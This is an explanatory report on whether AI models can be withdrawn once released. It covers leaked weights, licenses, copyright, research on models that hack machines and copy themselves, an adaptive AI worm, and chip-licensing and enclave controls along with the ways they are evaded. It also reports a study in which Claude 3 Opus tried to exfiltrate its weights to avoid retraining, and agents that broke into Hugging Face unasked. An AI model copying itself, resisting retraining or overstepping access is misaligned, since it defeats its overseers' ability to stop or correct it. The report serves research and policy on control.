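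Users also put the model on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta sent takedown requests. In its notice to GitHub, dated March 20, Meta (2023) claimed to own the copyright. GitHub applied the notice to the repository Meta had reported and users' copies of it, 403 repositories in total. By then the model had been public for more than two weeks, and the notice had no effect on files people had already downloaded.

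In a June letter, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal complained that the leak had made LLaMA "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight", and criticized Meta's vetting of applicants as minimal. Hawley's office quoted the letter in a statement, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). Stricter vetting might have delayed the leak, but a single careless or dishonest recipient is enough to cause one.

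Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024 but still couldn't recall its model. Its researchers released WizardLM-2 on April 15 and deleted it from GitHub and Hugging Face within hours. They said, as quoted by Android Authority, that they had "accidentally missed" the toxicity testing Microsoft required before any release. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had downloaded the model before the deletion and re-uploaded it to both sites. A week later it had spread so widely that 404 Media thought nobody could ever remove it from the internet.

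At least one company, the hosting firm OctoAI, was also running the model for its customers. Its blog post *Toxicity test results for WizardLM-2 8x22B* describes how OctoAI put the model online almost as Microsoft was withdrawing it. In the post, OctoAI still invited readers to try it. Microsoft's researchers had made WizardLM-2 by further training Mixtral-8x22B, which belonged to Mistral AI, so Microsoft couldn't have withdrawn the underlying model either.

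The researchers said they were quickly completing the missing test, which suggests a lapse in procedure more than a newly discovered danger. But a developer that discovered a danger a few hours after release would have been in the same position.

In 2025 Microsoft released and then partly withdrew VibeVoice, a text-to-speech model that can produce a 90-minute conversation between four speakers. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025), the project's GitHub page, dates the release to August 25. On September 5 Microsoft announced that it had removed the code after finding uses "inconsistent with the stated intent". It also took down the larger version of the weights but left the smaller version, with 1.5 billion parameters, on Hugging Face. The project page still linked to the smaller version in 2026.

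Someone had saved a copy of the larger version on September 4. The Hugging Face collection *vibevoice-models* offers that copy under the MIT license, the same permissive license as the original release. The collection also includes a speech-recognition model that Microsoft didn't release until January 2026, so the withdrawn weights were still available more than four months after their removal.

The collection's description presents three of Microsoft's protections against misuse as built into the weights: a spoken disclaimer, a hidden watermark in the audio and a log of requests. The log can't be built in, because weights are a file of numbers and can't record anything. Requests are logged only if the person running the model uses software that logs them.

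A more recent notice from Meta, sent in May 2026 to the Heretic project, had a clearer effect. Heretic's software removes the safety training from language models. According to AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response*, the project deleted its modified Llama models from every repository it controlled. Meta could reach Heretic because the project published its work openly. It had no similar way to reach people who had already downloaded the modified models, or people who used Heretic's software to modify their own copies of Llama.

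### What the licenses reserve

Meta's Llama license requires users to delete the model when the license terminates. ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* (2026), an entry in an archive of companies' terms, rates the termination clause "high" in severity. If the firm with the payments agent had built it on Llama, broken the license and received a termination notice, it would have to delete the copies of the weights in its office and on its rented server, and Meta could sue if it kept them.

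The clause relies on the firm to delete the model. Meta can't inspect the firm's disks, and the firm couldn't easily prove that it had done so, since an empty disk doesn't rule out a copy somewhere else. The copy on the bookkeeper's server might survive because nobody at the firm remembered it.

OpenRAIL, a family of licenses written for AI models, goes further, with a clause that reserves the developer's right to restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise". This clearly permits the kind of remote shutdown that Revlon suffered. But Logisticon had access to Revlon's computers, whereas a file of weights gives its developer no such access. The developer could distribute the weights with a program that checks for permission, but users could load them into a different program.

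The words "or otherwise" might cover less direct methods, such as asking a cloud company to stop serving the model. The developer could make that request without the clause, and it would work only if the company cooperated.

The copyright grant in Apache 2.0, a common open-source license, is irrevocable. The developer can stop offering the download and release its next model on different terms, but a user who already has the weights and follows the license may keep using them, whatever the developer later discovers about the model. By choosing this license, the developer gives up the power to end that legal right, which is the only form of revocation it could have carried out alone.

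That promise is valuable to a business. Nayara lost services it had paid for, and The Crew's players lost a game, but a firm that builds a product on Apache-licensed weights can't lose its permission to use them just because the supplier changes its plans. Meta released its new open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, under Apache 2.0, which Willison (2026) welcomed as a change from the "janky Llama licenses of old". If Muse Glimmer turned out to be dangerous, Meta might want law-abiding users to delete it, but it couldn't demand that they do so.

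### Whether copyright covers weights

Meta's notice to GitHub relied on its claim to own the copyright in LLaMA. GitHub's response didn't settle whether weights can be copyrighted, which lawyers still dispute.

American copyright protects works by human authors, and no person writes a model's weights. A training program starts with roughly random numbers and adjusts them in a huge number of small steps to make the model better at predicting its training data. One critic of Meta's notice proposed contesting it by arguing that copyright doesn't cover a neural network trained on public data.

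Developers can argue that people choose the data, design the network and decide what the training should reward. They can also compare weights to object code, which copyright covers even though a compiler produces it automatically. The comparison is imperfect because object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, whereas weights don't translate anything the developer wrote. Much of the text used to train them also belongs to other people. A court might still find enough human choice for copyright to apply, either in the selection of the data or in later training on examples that the developer's staff wrote.

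If copyright doesn't cover weights, a license is only a contract and binds only those who accepted it. Whoever leaked LLaMA probably broke an agreement with Meta, but people who got the file through 4chan had never made one, so Meta couldn't sue them for copying it. Trade-secret law wouldn't help much once a model was on public websites, because it protects information only while it is secret.

If copyright did not protect model weights, OpenRAIL's restrictions would bind new users only if whoever gave them the model got them to agree. Llama's duty to delete would still bind the original licensee, but Meta would have to sue for breach of contract, which usually offers weaker remedies than a copyright claim. Apache's irrevocable grant would hardly matter, because nobody would need permission.

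Even a doubtful copyright can be useful against a website, however. Meta's notices worked on GitHub, which had little to gain from a lawsuit over other people's files, and on Heretic, which chose to comply. No court decided whether the weights were protected. The notices would have worked less well on someone who was anonymous or who wanted a court to decide.

### Chinese models in American companies

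A government may want companies to stop using a model even when the developer is happy for them to continue. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on the use of Chinese open-weight models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) puts the Chinese share of model downloads from Hugging Face at 41%.

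Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the chairmen's warning that removing these models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen say this about foreign technology in general, based on the experience with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. Congress funded a $5 billion program to "rip and replace" that equipment in American telephone networks. For AI models, the chairmen warn that replacement "can take months of work" and that the models are far harder to find than a piece of equipment.

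Replacing a model would probably take one company months. Cosmic moved its agents from Fable to another model automatically, but it hadn't modified Fable. A company that has trained a Chinese model further on its own records would have to repeat that training with a new model and test the result. Across the whole economy, finding the models could take longer than replacing them. One company may download a model, adapt it, rename it and sell it inside a product to another company that never learns the model's origin. The chairmen therefore recommend an "AI bill of materials", which would list the models inside a product. They also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure.

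The chairmen are arguing for an American competitor to these models, so they have a reason to stress the downsides of waiting. But a government that wanted to remove an American open-weight model would face the same difficult search.

A ban would also stop only the organizations that obey it. The foreword cites break-ins at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the attacker was running downloaded weights, no order to DeepSeek or to American companies would have switched the model off.

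This limits what the government achieved by suspending Fable and Mythos in June. According to the chairmen, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack programs about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Users can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but that would apply to future releases, not to weights people abroad already have.

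### Models that copied themselves

People made the copies in all these cases, but in May 2026 the research group Palisade Research reported tests in which models made them (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The researchers gave an agent one instruction, to break into another machine and set up a working copy of a model there. They had built each target machine with one easily exploited weakness and no additional defenses. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests on the new machine.

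The tests covered four models from the open-weight Qwen family, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table shows results on the first target for the Qwen models and the newest hosted ones. The published success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, so the last column adds the rate for all runs.

| Model | Weights it copied | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
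|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Its own | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

The rate without refusals better indicates what a determined person could do with these models, because the refusals were inconsistent and a user could avoid them by describing the task differently. With an open-weight model, a user can also remove the training that causes refusals. The rate for all runs better indicates how much that training helps when it is left intact. The training stopped more than half of the attempts by the largest Qwen model and by GPT-5.4.

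Claude and GPT are hosted models whose weights were never on the test machines, so they couldn't copy themselves. The researchers instead stored Qwen weights on the starting machine for them to copy. Anthropic could have stopped the Claude agent by closing its account, but any copy of Qwen the agent had already installed would have kept running.

The copies could also make further copies. The largest Qwen model's success rate fell from 19% on the first target to 9% on the second and 6% on the third, each of which had a different weakness. In a separate test, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India. It made the three copies in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention. If each step had the 33% success rate of the first target, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 attempts, so the run shows that a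 chain is possible but doesn't measure how often one would succeed.

Earlier tests had covered parts of this process. Air and colleagues cite work by Pan and colleagues in which an older Qwen model copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the second machine. RepliBench, a set of tests, had scored models on separate skills, such as obtaining computing power, without combining them. The Palisade tests were the first to combine the break-in with the copying.

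The agents in these experiments were following instructions, so the results measure ability. Evidence about whether a model would copy itself unasked is more mixed. In one controlled test that Air and colleagues describe, Claude 3 Opus tried to send its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials after researchers trained it on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. The success rate in the UK AI Security Institute's self-copying tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but the institute reported no spontaneous attempts. There is still reason for caution, because the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had not been told to do so.

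#### A worm in a closed network

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described one that uses an open-weight model to make a separate plan for each machine it encounters. They released it on an isolated network of 33 machines, including Windows and Linux computers and smaller internet-connected devices.

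*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later review, reports that in fifteen seven-day experiments, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the first. According to the review, this is better evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it could stay hidden, since the network was deliberately vulnerable and the researchers hadn't tried to make the worm hard to detect. The researchers had built in ways to contain it and left operational details out of their paper.

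The worm ran its model on machines it had taken over, so it needed no account with an AI company. Guan and colleagues point out that a company's refusals and usage limits are irrelevant to such a program. An order like the one against Fable would be irrelevant too. But according to the review, familiar defenses still interrupt the worm's spread: repairing the flaws, isolating infected machines, dividing a network into separate parts and revoking stolen credentials.

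### Soft targets, large files and scarce processors

There are good reasons to doubt that these results would carry over to the open internet, and Air and colleagues concede several of them. Their targets lacked the firewalls and intrusion alarms of a well-run company, and each stored login details where few real systems would. On the internet, a model would also have to find a machine that was reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run it, whereas the test agents started with a known target. The researchers think finding such a machine would probably be the main obstacle.

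The success rates may not stay low, though. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, completed the Palisade task in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, completed it in 81%. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since. Weak targets are also common enough to matter, as shown by the botnets that run on old routers and video recorders. A model that can find enough neglected servers can copy itself without breaking into a well-defended system such as a bank's.

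The size of the files is another obstacle. The largest Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes. A server with a one-gigabit connection can send that in about 16 minutes, but a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need 13 hours. Such a transfer should be easy to notice, as should a processor that suddenly starts running a large model.

Air and colleagues reply that companies working with AI routinely move files of this size, and that the agents didn't always transfer or set up the copies in the same way. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while they cite a median of 10 days for a company to notice an intruder. Their warning is fair for companies with many AI servers, but less convincing for a firm that has never run a model, where anyone watching would find it unusual for 119 gigabytes to arrive overnight.

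A model also needs suitable processors. The largest Qwen model ran on two Nvidia H100s, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. The 27-billion-parameter model needed one older A100, which rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Few machines on the public internet have such hardware, so a self-copying model could run on far fewer of them than Conficker could.

This limit may not last. *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran capable AI models on cheap TV boxes in experiments. Anthropic warned that small models might soon be able to spread across such devices on their own. Kimwolf's operators have already shown that many TV boxes are badly protected. However, a box that can run a model may still be too slow to attack other machines effectively, and Anthropic had not seen criminals use models this way.

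Page (2026) notes in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that outside experts also disagreed about whether the worm was cause for panic. Its creators told Mogensen (2026), in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*, that the prototype could help the world prepare. The evidence so far supports preparation more than panic, because models can complete the whole process against easy targets, but neither study shows that copies could survive against defenders who were looking for them.

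### Who could still stop a copy

Other companies and people may have power the developer lacks over where copies are stored, the machines they run on and the money that pays for those machines.

In some of the Palisade runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. Those downloads would have failed if Hugging Face had removed the model. But in most successful runs the agent copied the weights directly, so removal wouldn't have affected those runs.

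Repositories also have to decide which models to remove. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models that their makers advertised as having no safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face removed a version of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 whose maker had openly marketed it for cyberattacks. A similar version by the same maker was still there in November, and Hugging Face didn't explain why it had treated the two differently.

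Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into systems, but a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for that. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, argues that removing safeguards simply makes a model answer every question. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. This is a good argument for taking the models down, even though doing so can't recall copies already downloaded, because many people who would download a ready-made model wouldn't know how to make one.

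A hosting firm has more direct power because it can shut down any machine it rents out. If its contract with the customer allows this, the firm doesn't have to own the model or prove that a license has ended, but it must know which machine to stop. In Palisade's chain, the four machines belonged to three cloud companies and were in four countries. All three companies would have had to act before any remaining copy made another, or remove copies faster than new ones appeared, as with botnets. The Fable shutdown also needed three companies, but each already knew where it was offering the model.

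Payment services could cut off a copy that rents its own machine. At $1 to $2 an hour, running the smaller Qwen model would cost $720 to $1,440 for a 30-day month. If a bank or card company froze the account, the hosting firm would eventually stop the machine for nonpayment. The bank or card company would first need a reason to link the account to the copy, and the copy could keep running until the bill fell due. Freezing accounts would not stop a copy on a hacked machine. Guan and colleagues put the attacker's extra cost for each new infection at zero, because the victims pay for the computing.

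The owners of the processors can still disconnect or erase their own machines. National campaigns to notify owners of computers infected with Conficker had no visible effect. But the owner of an A100 has more reason to take notice than someone with an old home PC, because a copy of the model occupies a processor that the owner could be using or renting out, and slows down whatever else is running on it.

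Defenders could also clean the more powerful infected machines first. In the worm study's design, copies on small devices could use a model running on one of those machines. Cleaning the powerful machines would leave these copies without a model to plan their next attack, much as CrowdStrike weakened Sality by starting with its super peers. Defenders would lose that advantage if each TV box could run a capable model of its own.

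## Chips and secure enclaves that require a renewed license

A large model needs suitable processors wherever its weights end up, so some researchers have proposed AI chips that would run only while they had a signed license for a fixed amount of computation. A regulator could revoke permission by declining to issue the next license, without having to find the machine or get a message through to it. The chip would stop when its current license ran out.

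Aarne and colleagues at the think tank CNAS and Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND described this idea, called offline licensing, in 2024. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out a minimal version that might be added to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that starts and controls a chip. "Offline" means the chip needs no internet connection, since its owner can request a license by email and load the file by hand.

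A related proposal locks the model's weights instead and gives the key only to approved hardware.

### How a chip would check its license

Each chip in Petrie's design has a unique device ID that the owner can read but can't easily change. It also has a private identity key, and the manufacturer records the matching public key. The chip can use its private key to sign an attestation, a statement of which chip it is and what software it is running.

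A license is a small file with one chip's device ID, a license number and an allowance of clock cycles, the tiny steps in which a chip works. The regulator signs the file with its own key. The chip then does the following:

1. When it starts, it verifies that its manufacturer signed the firmware, so the owner can't load a version that skips the license check.
2. It looks for a stored license and checks the regulator's signature, the device ID and the license number, which must be higher than any it has used before.
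3. It permanently records the license number and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. It works normally while the meter counts down with each clock cycle.
5. At zero it halts and looks for another license. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute until a valid license arrives.

A chip that stops working when its license expires is hard-fail. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also describes a gentler default, in which an unlicensed chip runs at reduced capacity. This would harm an honest owner less if a license arrived late, but the chip might still be fast enough to run a small model.

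Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 cycles. A chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use them up in about 7.7 days. Counting cycles avoids relying on a calendar clock that the chip's owner could turn back, but the count is only a rough substitute for an end date. A chip in storage uses no cycles, so its owner could save up licenses and run it long after the regulator had stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that, before issuing more licenses, the regulator should demand an attestation that the chip has used its earlier ones.

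When the meter reaches zero, everything on the chip stops, including any instance that is already running. This is also the method's main drawback, because if the regulator refused to renew the license for the cloud company's chip because of the payments agent, any other customers' programs on that chip would stop too. Chip licenses are better suited to disabling smuggled chips or a whole data center than to stopping one misbehaving agent.

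Chips and secure enclaves that require a renewed license would do little against a model that breaks into someone else's server. The intruding copy would run under the server owner's valid license, and the regulator could stop it only by stopping the owner's chip.

### Thirty-day and daily licenses

If a regulator decides at a random moment to stop renewing a chip's 30-day license, the chip stays usable for 15 days on average and 30 days at most. As with certificates, the average is half the license's lifetime. The table compares this with shorter licenses for a fleet of 100,000 chips. It assumes that the chips run constantly, renew at different times, keep no spare licenses and have room to record 100 used licenses.

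| | 30-day license | 7-day license | 1-day license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average use after revocation | 15 days | 3.5 days | 12 hours |
| Longest use after revocation | 30 days | 7 days | 24 hours |
| Licenses issued per day | 3,333 | 14,286 | 100,000 |
| Chips stopped by a one-day outage of the license service | 3.3% | 14% | All |
| Time until a chip's record is full | 8.2 years | 1.9 years | 100 days |

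A computer could easily issue 100,000 licenses a day, which is little more than one a second. But no regulator's staff could review that many applications, so renewal would have to be automatic unless an official had blocked a particular owner.

Outages are a bigger problem. With daily licenses, a failure lasting a day would stop every chip in the fleet, including any that a hospital or a bank depended on. Petrie would let owners store several licenses to prevent this. A chip with seven spare daily licenses could run through a week's outage, but a revoked owner could then continue for 7.5 days on average and eight at most. That is still much shorter than with 30-day licenses and no spares.

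The last row of the table describes a limit of Petrie's own design. To stop owners from reusing a license, the chip has to record the license number in memory they can't erase. Petrie proposes eFuses, tiny links that the chip can burn once and never restore, but estimates that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of this memory. If each license uses one bit and a chip has 100, it could accept daily licenses for only 100 days. Restarts use up the bits faster, because the chip loses the rest of its current license when the power goes off and needs another.

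Petrie also describes a version without this record. The chip generates a request containing a random number, and the regulator signs a reply that works only for that request, so the chip doesn't need to remember old replies. But the chip needs a new reply every time it starts, and its owner can't stockpile ordinary licenses for an outage. Daily licensing would probably need either this version or new hardware with more secure memory.

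### Locking the weights

A developer could get more precise control by encrypting its model's weights and releasing the key only to a secure enclave. An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose contents the rest of the machine can't read, even if the owner wants it to.

Suppose the payments agent's developer had given the firm encrypted weights and kept the key on its own server. When the firm starts the agent, its machine opens an enclave and loads the program that runs the model. The chip calculates a fingerprint of that program and signs an attestation containing the fingerprint and a random number the developer's server has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old attestation.

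The developer's server then checks that a genuine chip signed the attestation, that the program is a version the developer approved, and that the firm still has a valid license. If so, it sends the key in a form that only this enclave can open. The enclave decrypts the weights, and the agent starts.

To revoke the license, the developer sets its server to withhold the key. The bookkeeper might still have the encrypted file, but he couldn't start another instance from it. A model that copied the file to a hacked server couldn't start an instance there either, even if the server's chip was licensed.

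Refusing the key doesn't stop an instance that is already running, because its enclave has the decrypted weights in memory. The instance could continue for months if nobody restarted the machine. To prevent this, the developer could approve only programs that request new permission every hour and erase the weights if they don't get it. The firm couldn't remove this check, because the altered program would have a different fingerprint and the server would refuse it the key. A revoked instance would run for another half an hour on average, provided the program had a clock the firm couldn't stop. The firm's payments would also stop whenever the developer's server was down for more than an hour.

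These protections don't help once someone has the decrypted weights outside an enclave, because the weights are then an ordinary file that will run on any suitable machine. They could get out through a flaw in an enclave, or a dishonest employee of the developer could copy them before they are encrypted.

The same method would let a developer publish a model for anyone to download while keeping control over who can run it. People could store and share the encrypted file, but each would need a key from the developer to run it. This would avoid the problem Microsoft had with WizardLM-2, where people who had downloaded the model could keep using it. But the method would also remove much of the reason for choosing an open-weight model, because users could examine or retrain the weights only with programs the developer approved. If the developer went out of business, the model would become useless,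 as The Crew did when Ubisoft closed its servers.

A developer could instead leave the weights readable but mark them by training the model to give an odd answer to a secret question. It could then ask that question of any service it suspected of running an unlicensed copy. The odd answer would be evidence for a lawsuit, much as AACS LA uses variations in a film to help trace a copied disc. But the copy would keep running, and further training might remove the mark.

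### Older chips, tampering and stolen keys

Neither method controls a chip that lacks the necessary features. Petrie thought offline licensing could begin within a year, because Nvidia's public description of its H100 suggested the chip already had the essential security features. A more secure version built into new hardware would take two to four years. But existing chips would need the firmware update, and their owners would have little reason to install software that could stop the chips from working.

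Governments could require the update by law, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. Petrie also suggests that companies that refuse it should lose easy approval for future chip purchases. These measures would probably work on large cloud companies, which own most AI chips and want to buy more, but not on a smuggler with no warranty to lose. The smaller Qwen model in Palisade's tests ran on a single A100, an older chip than the H100, so a self-copying model could keep using old chips for years after new ones required licenses.

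An owner may try to undo the update by loading the older firmware. To prevent this, the chip permanently records the lowest version it may run. But if the manufacturer ever releases firmware with a flaw in the license check, owners who stay on that version can exploit the flaw indefinitely.

Physical attacks are harder to prevent, because the owner has the chip and plenty of time. Someone might interfere with the wires that carry the meter's signals so that it counts too slowly. Kulp and colleagues suggest taking several readings and comparing them, and Petrie adds that the chip should discard its remaining allowance if the readings differ. Petrie concedes that the firmware version is vulnerable to physical attack but argues that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips.

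Chips that require a renewed license are a good way to stop someone from training a frontier model, which takes thousands of chips. They are less effective at stopping someone from running an existing model, since Palisade's largest Qwen model needed only two H100s. If the weights are encrypted, one successful attack on one enclave could be enough, because the attacker could publish the decrypted file. An attacker who extracted a chip's identity key could also forge its attestations to obtain the key to the weights.

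Later designs try to make tampering harder. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the British research funding agency ARIA, describes a proposed security system called flexHEG. As *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) explains, a tamper-proof box would enclose each AI chip together with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could enforce a license and finer limits, such as a cap on the total computation in a training run. It could also prove that the chip had obeyed them without revealing the owner's data. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers building the system into new chips, adding it to existing ones, and using firmware alone. The full system is still a concept, and *Toward a Global Regime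 for Compute Governance* recommends pursuing offline licensing in parallel.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) defends the simpler firmware measures on the grounds that they are not meant to be perfect, only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, alongside ordinary export controls. A scheme that disabled 90% of smuggled chips would succeed by that standard, but the other 10% could be more than enough to keep a dangerous model running after someone tried to withdraw it.

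A stolen signing key would be worse than any attack on a single chip. Anyone with the regulator's key could make valid licenses for every chip, just as anyone who guessed eMudhra's keys could make certificates. The chips check licenses against a public key stored in their firmware, so replacing a stolen key would require another firmware update on every chip, and owners who wanted to use forged licenses would avoid it. The manufacturer's signing key is equally sensitive, because a thief could use it to sign firmware with no license check.

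Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them such as two-thirds. If two of three regulators had to sign each license, a thief would need two keys, and licensing could continue while one regulator's service was down.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Whoever issues the licenses can stop chips for bad reasons as well as good ones. The US government had published no standard when it ordered foreigners off Fable. With chip licenses, a similar decision could stop all AI work in a company or country, including open-weight models running on the customer's own servers. Foreign buyers would have to trust the American government, or whoever else held the signing key, at every renewal.

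The number of signatures affects this risk too. If all three regulators have to sign, any one of them can stop a customer by refusing, but if only two have to sign, it takes two refusals. Using regulators in different countries would make political misuse harder but could delay a justified shutdown. Petrie doesn't name a regulator but argues that it shouldn't be the chip manufacturer, which might avoid denying licenses for fear of bad publicity.

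Nvidia opposes any such control in hardware. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in switch would help hackers and create a single point of failure in equipment such as medical scanners and air-traffic radar. The company compares the switch to a remote control that a car dealer keeps for the buyer's parking brake. It also cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and the government's access made people distrust it.

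Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since customers abroad may not buy chips that Washington can switch off. The argument is also strongest against a switch that someone can operate remotely and in secret, as Logisticon did with Revlon's software. Offline licensing needs no connection to the chip, so a hacker would have no channel for sending a stop command. Owners would know about the license when they bought the chip and could see when it expires.

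But the license service would still be a single point of failure. A hacker or a staff mistake that disabled it for long enough would stop every chip that depended on it. Nvidia also objects to controls that the user can't remove, but a license would be pointless if the user could remove it. Part of the dispute is therefore about who should have the final say over a chip after its sale, and better engineering can't settle that.

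In 2021 Nvidia limited how well some of its chips could mine cryptocurrency. Petrie thinks offline licensing would probably be simpler to build than that limit, because the chip wouldn't have to distinguish one kind of work from another. A working prototype might take three months and a more robust version six, although the details of Nvidia's designs aren't public.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

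Offline licensing exists only as designs, but Nvidia already offers software, Fleet Intelligence, that reports where its chips are. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software already monitors more than 100,000 data-center chips. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia has not given a start date for the requirement or explained what would happen to a company that refused.

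A trusted server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply after two milliseconds means the chip is at most about 186 miles away. A dishonest owner can delay the reply, but this only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem closer, the owner would need to reply from another machine near the server, using an identity key extracted from the chip.

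This method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited by Voltgrid News. It can show that a chip is probably in Malaysia and not in China, but it can't reliably tell two nearby data centers apart. It also can't show who is using the chip over the internet. Fleet Intelligence relies on attestations that work only on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on the H100.

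Congress may soon require some form of chip tracking. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee on March 26, 2026. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a version of the act to the annual defense bill. That version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a way to verify whether anyone had illegally diverted an exported data-center chip. The options include inspections, signed statements from trusted companies, and timed location checks.

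The main requirement in Huizenga's text is only to detect diversion. The text states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, hardware changes, or geofencing, which disables a chip outside a permitted area. It also excludes chips in the United States. Commerce would have to report within two years on stronger measures, including ways to prevent unauthorized use, so licensing could come up again then. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would cost $12 million through 2031, enough for about ten more employees to write the rules and handle applications.

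The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to questions about his account. Its decision two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes the account more believable, at least for newer chips.

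On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defense bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had already agreed and expected to release the text within days. Congress has not yet passed the act, and its final wording could differ from Huizenga's version. If the act keeps his one-year deadline and becomes law this winter, the rules would be due around the end of 2027. The government could then penalize a company whose chips had gone to a forbidden country, but the chips would keep running.

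## Laws on withdrawing a deployed model or agent

The European Union's AI Act lets officials order a company to take an AI system or model off the market, and in some cases to disable copies its customers already have. American state laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. How useful either approach is depends on whom officials can order to act, what that person must do, and whether the order affects copies other people hold.

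### Withdrawal and recall in the EU

Under the AI Act's definitions in the European Commission's *Article 3*, withdrawing an AI system means trying to keep it from reaching new customers, while recalling it means trying to get it back from its deployers, take it out of service or disable it. A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

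If the payments agent's developer withdrew it, no new firm could buy it, but the three existing instances would keep running. A recall would also cover those instances, because the firm is a deployer. But the act defines both measures by their aim, so a developer that told the firm to delete the weights could say it had carried out a recall even if the copy on the bookkeeper's server survived. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home as a hobby isn't a deployer, so the definition of recall doesn't cover that copy.

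Both definitions also refer to AI systems, such as the complete payments agent, not the models inside them. The EU amended the act in July 2026 but left the two definitions unchanged, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows. The European Commission's *Article 93* nevertheless lets the Commission, the EU's executive, ask a provider (usually the developer) to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Recalling a hosted model presumably means closing the service, as Anthropic did with Fable, but it is unclear what recalling an open-weight model would mean, because other people hold copies.

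#### What officials can order

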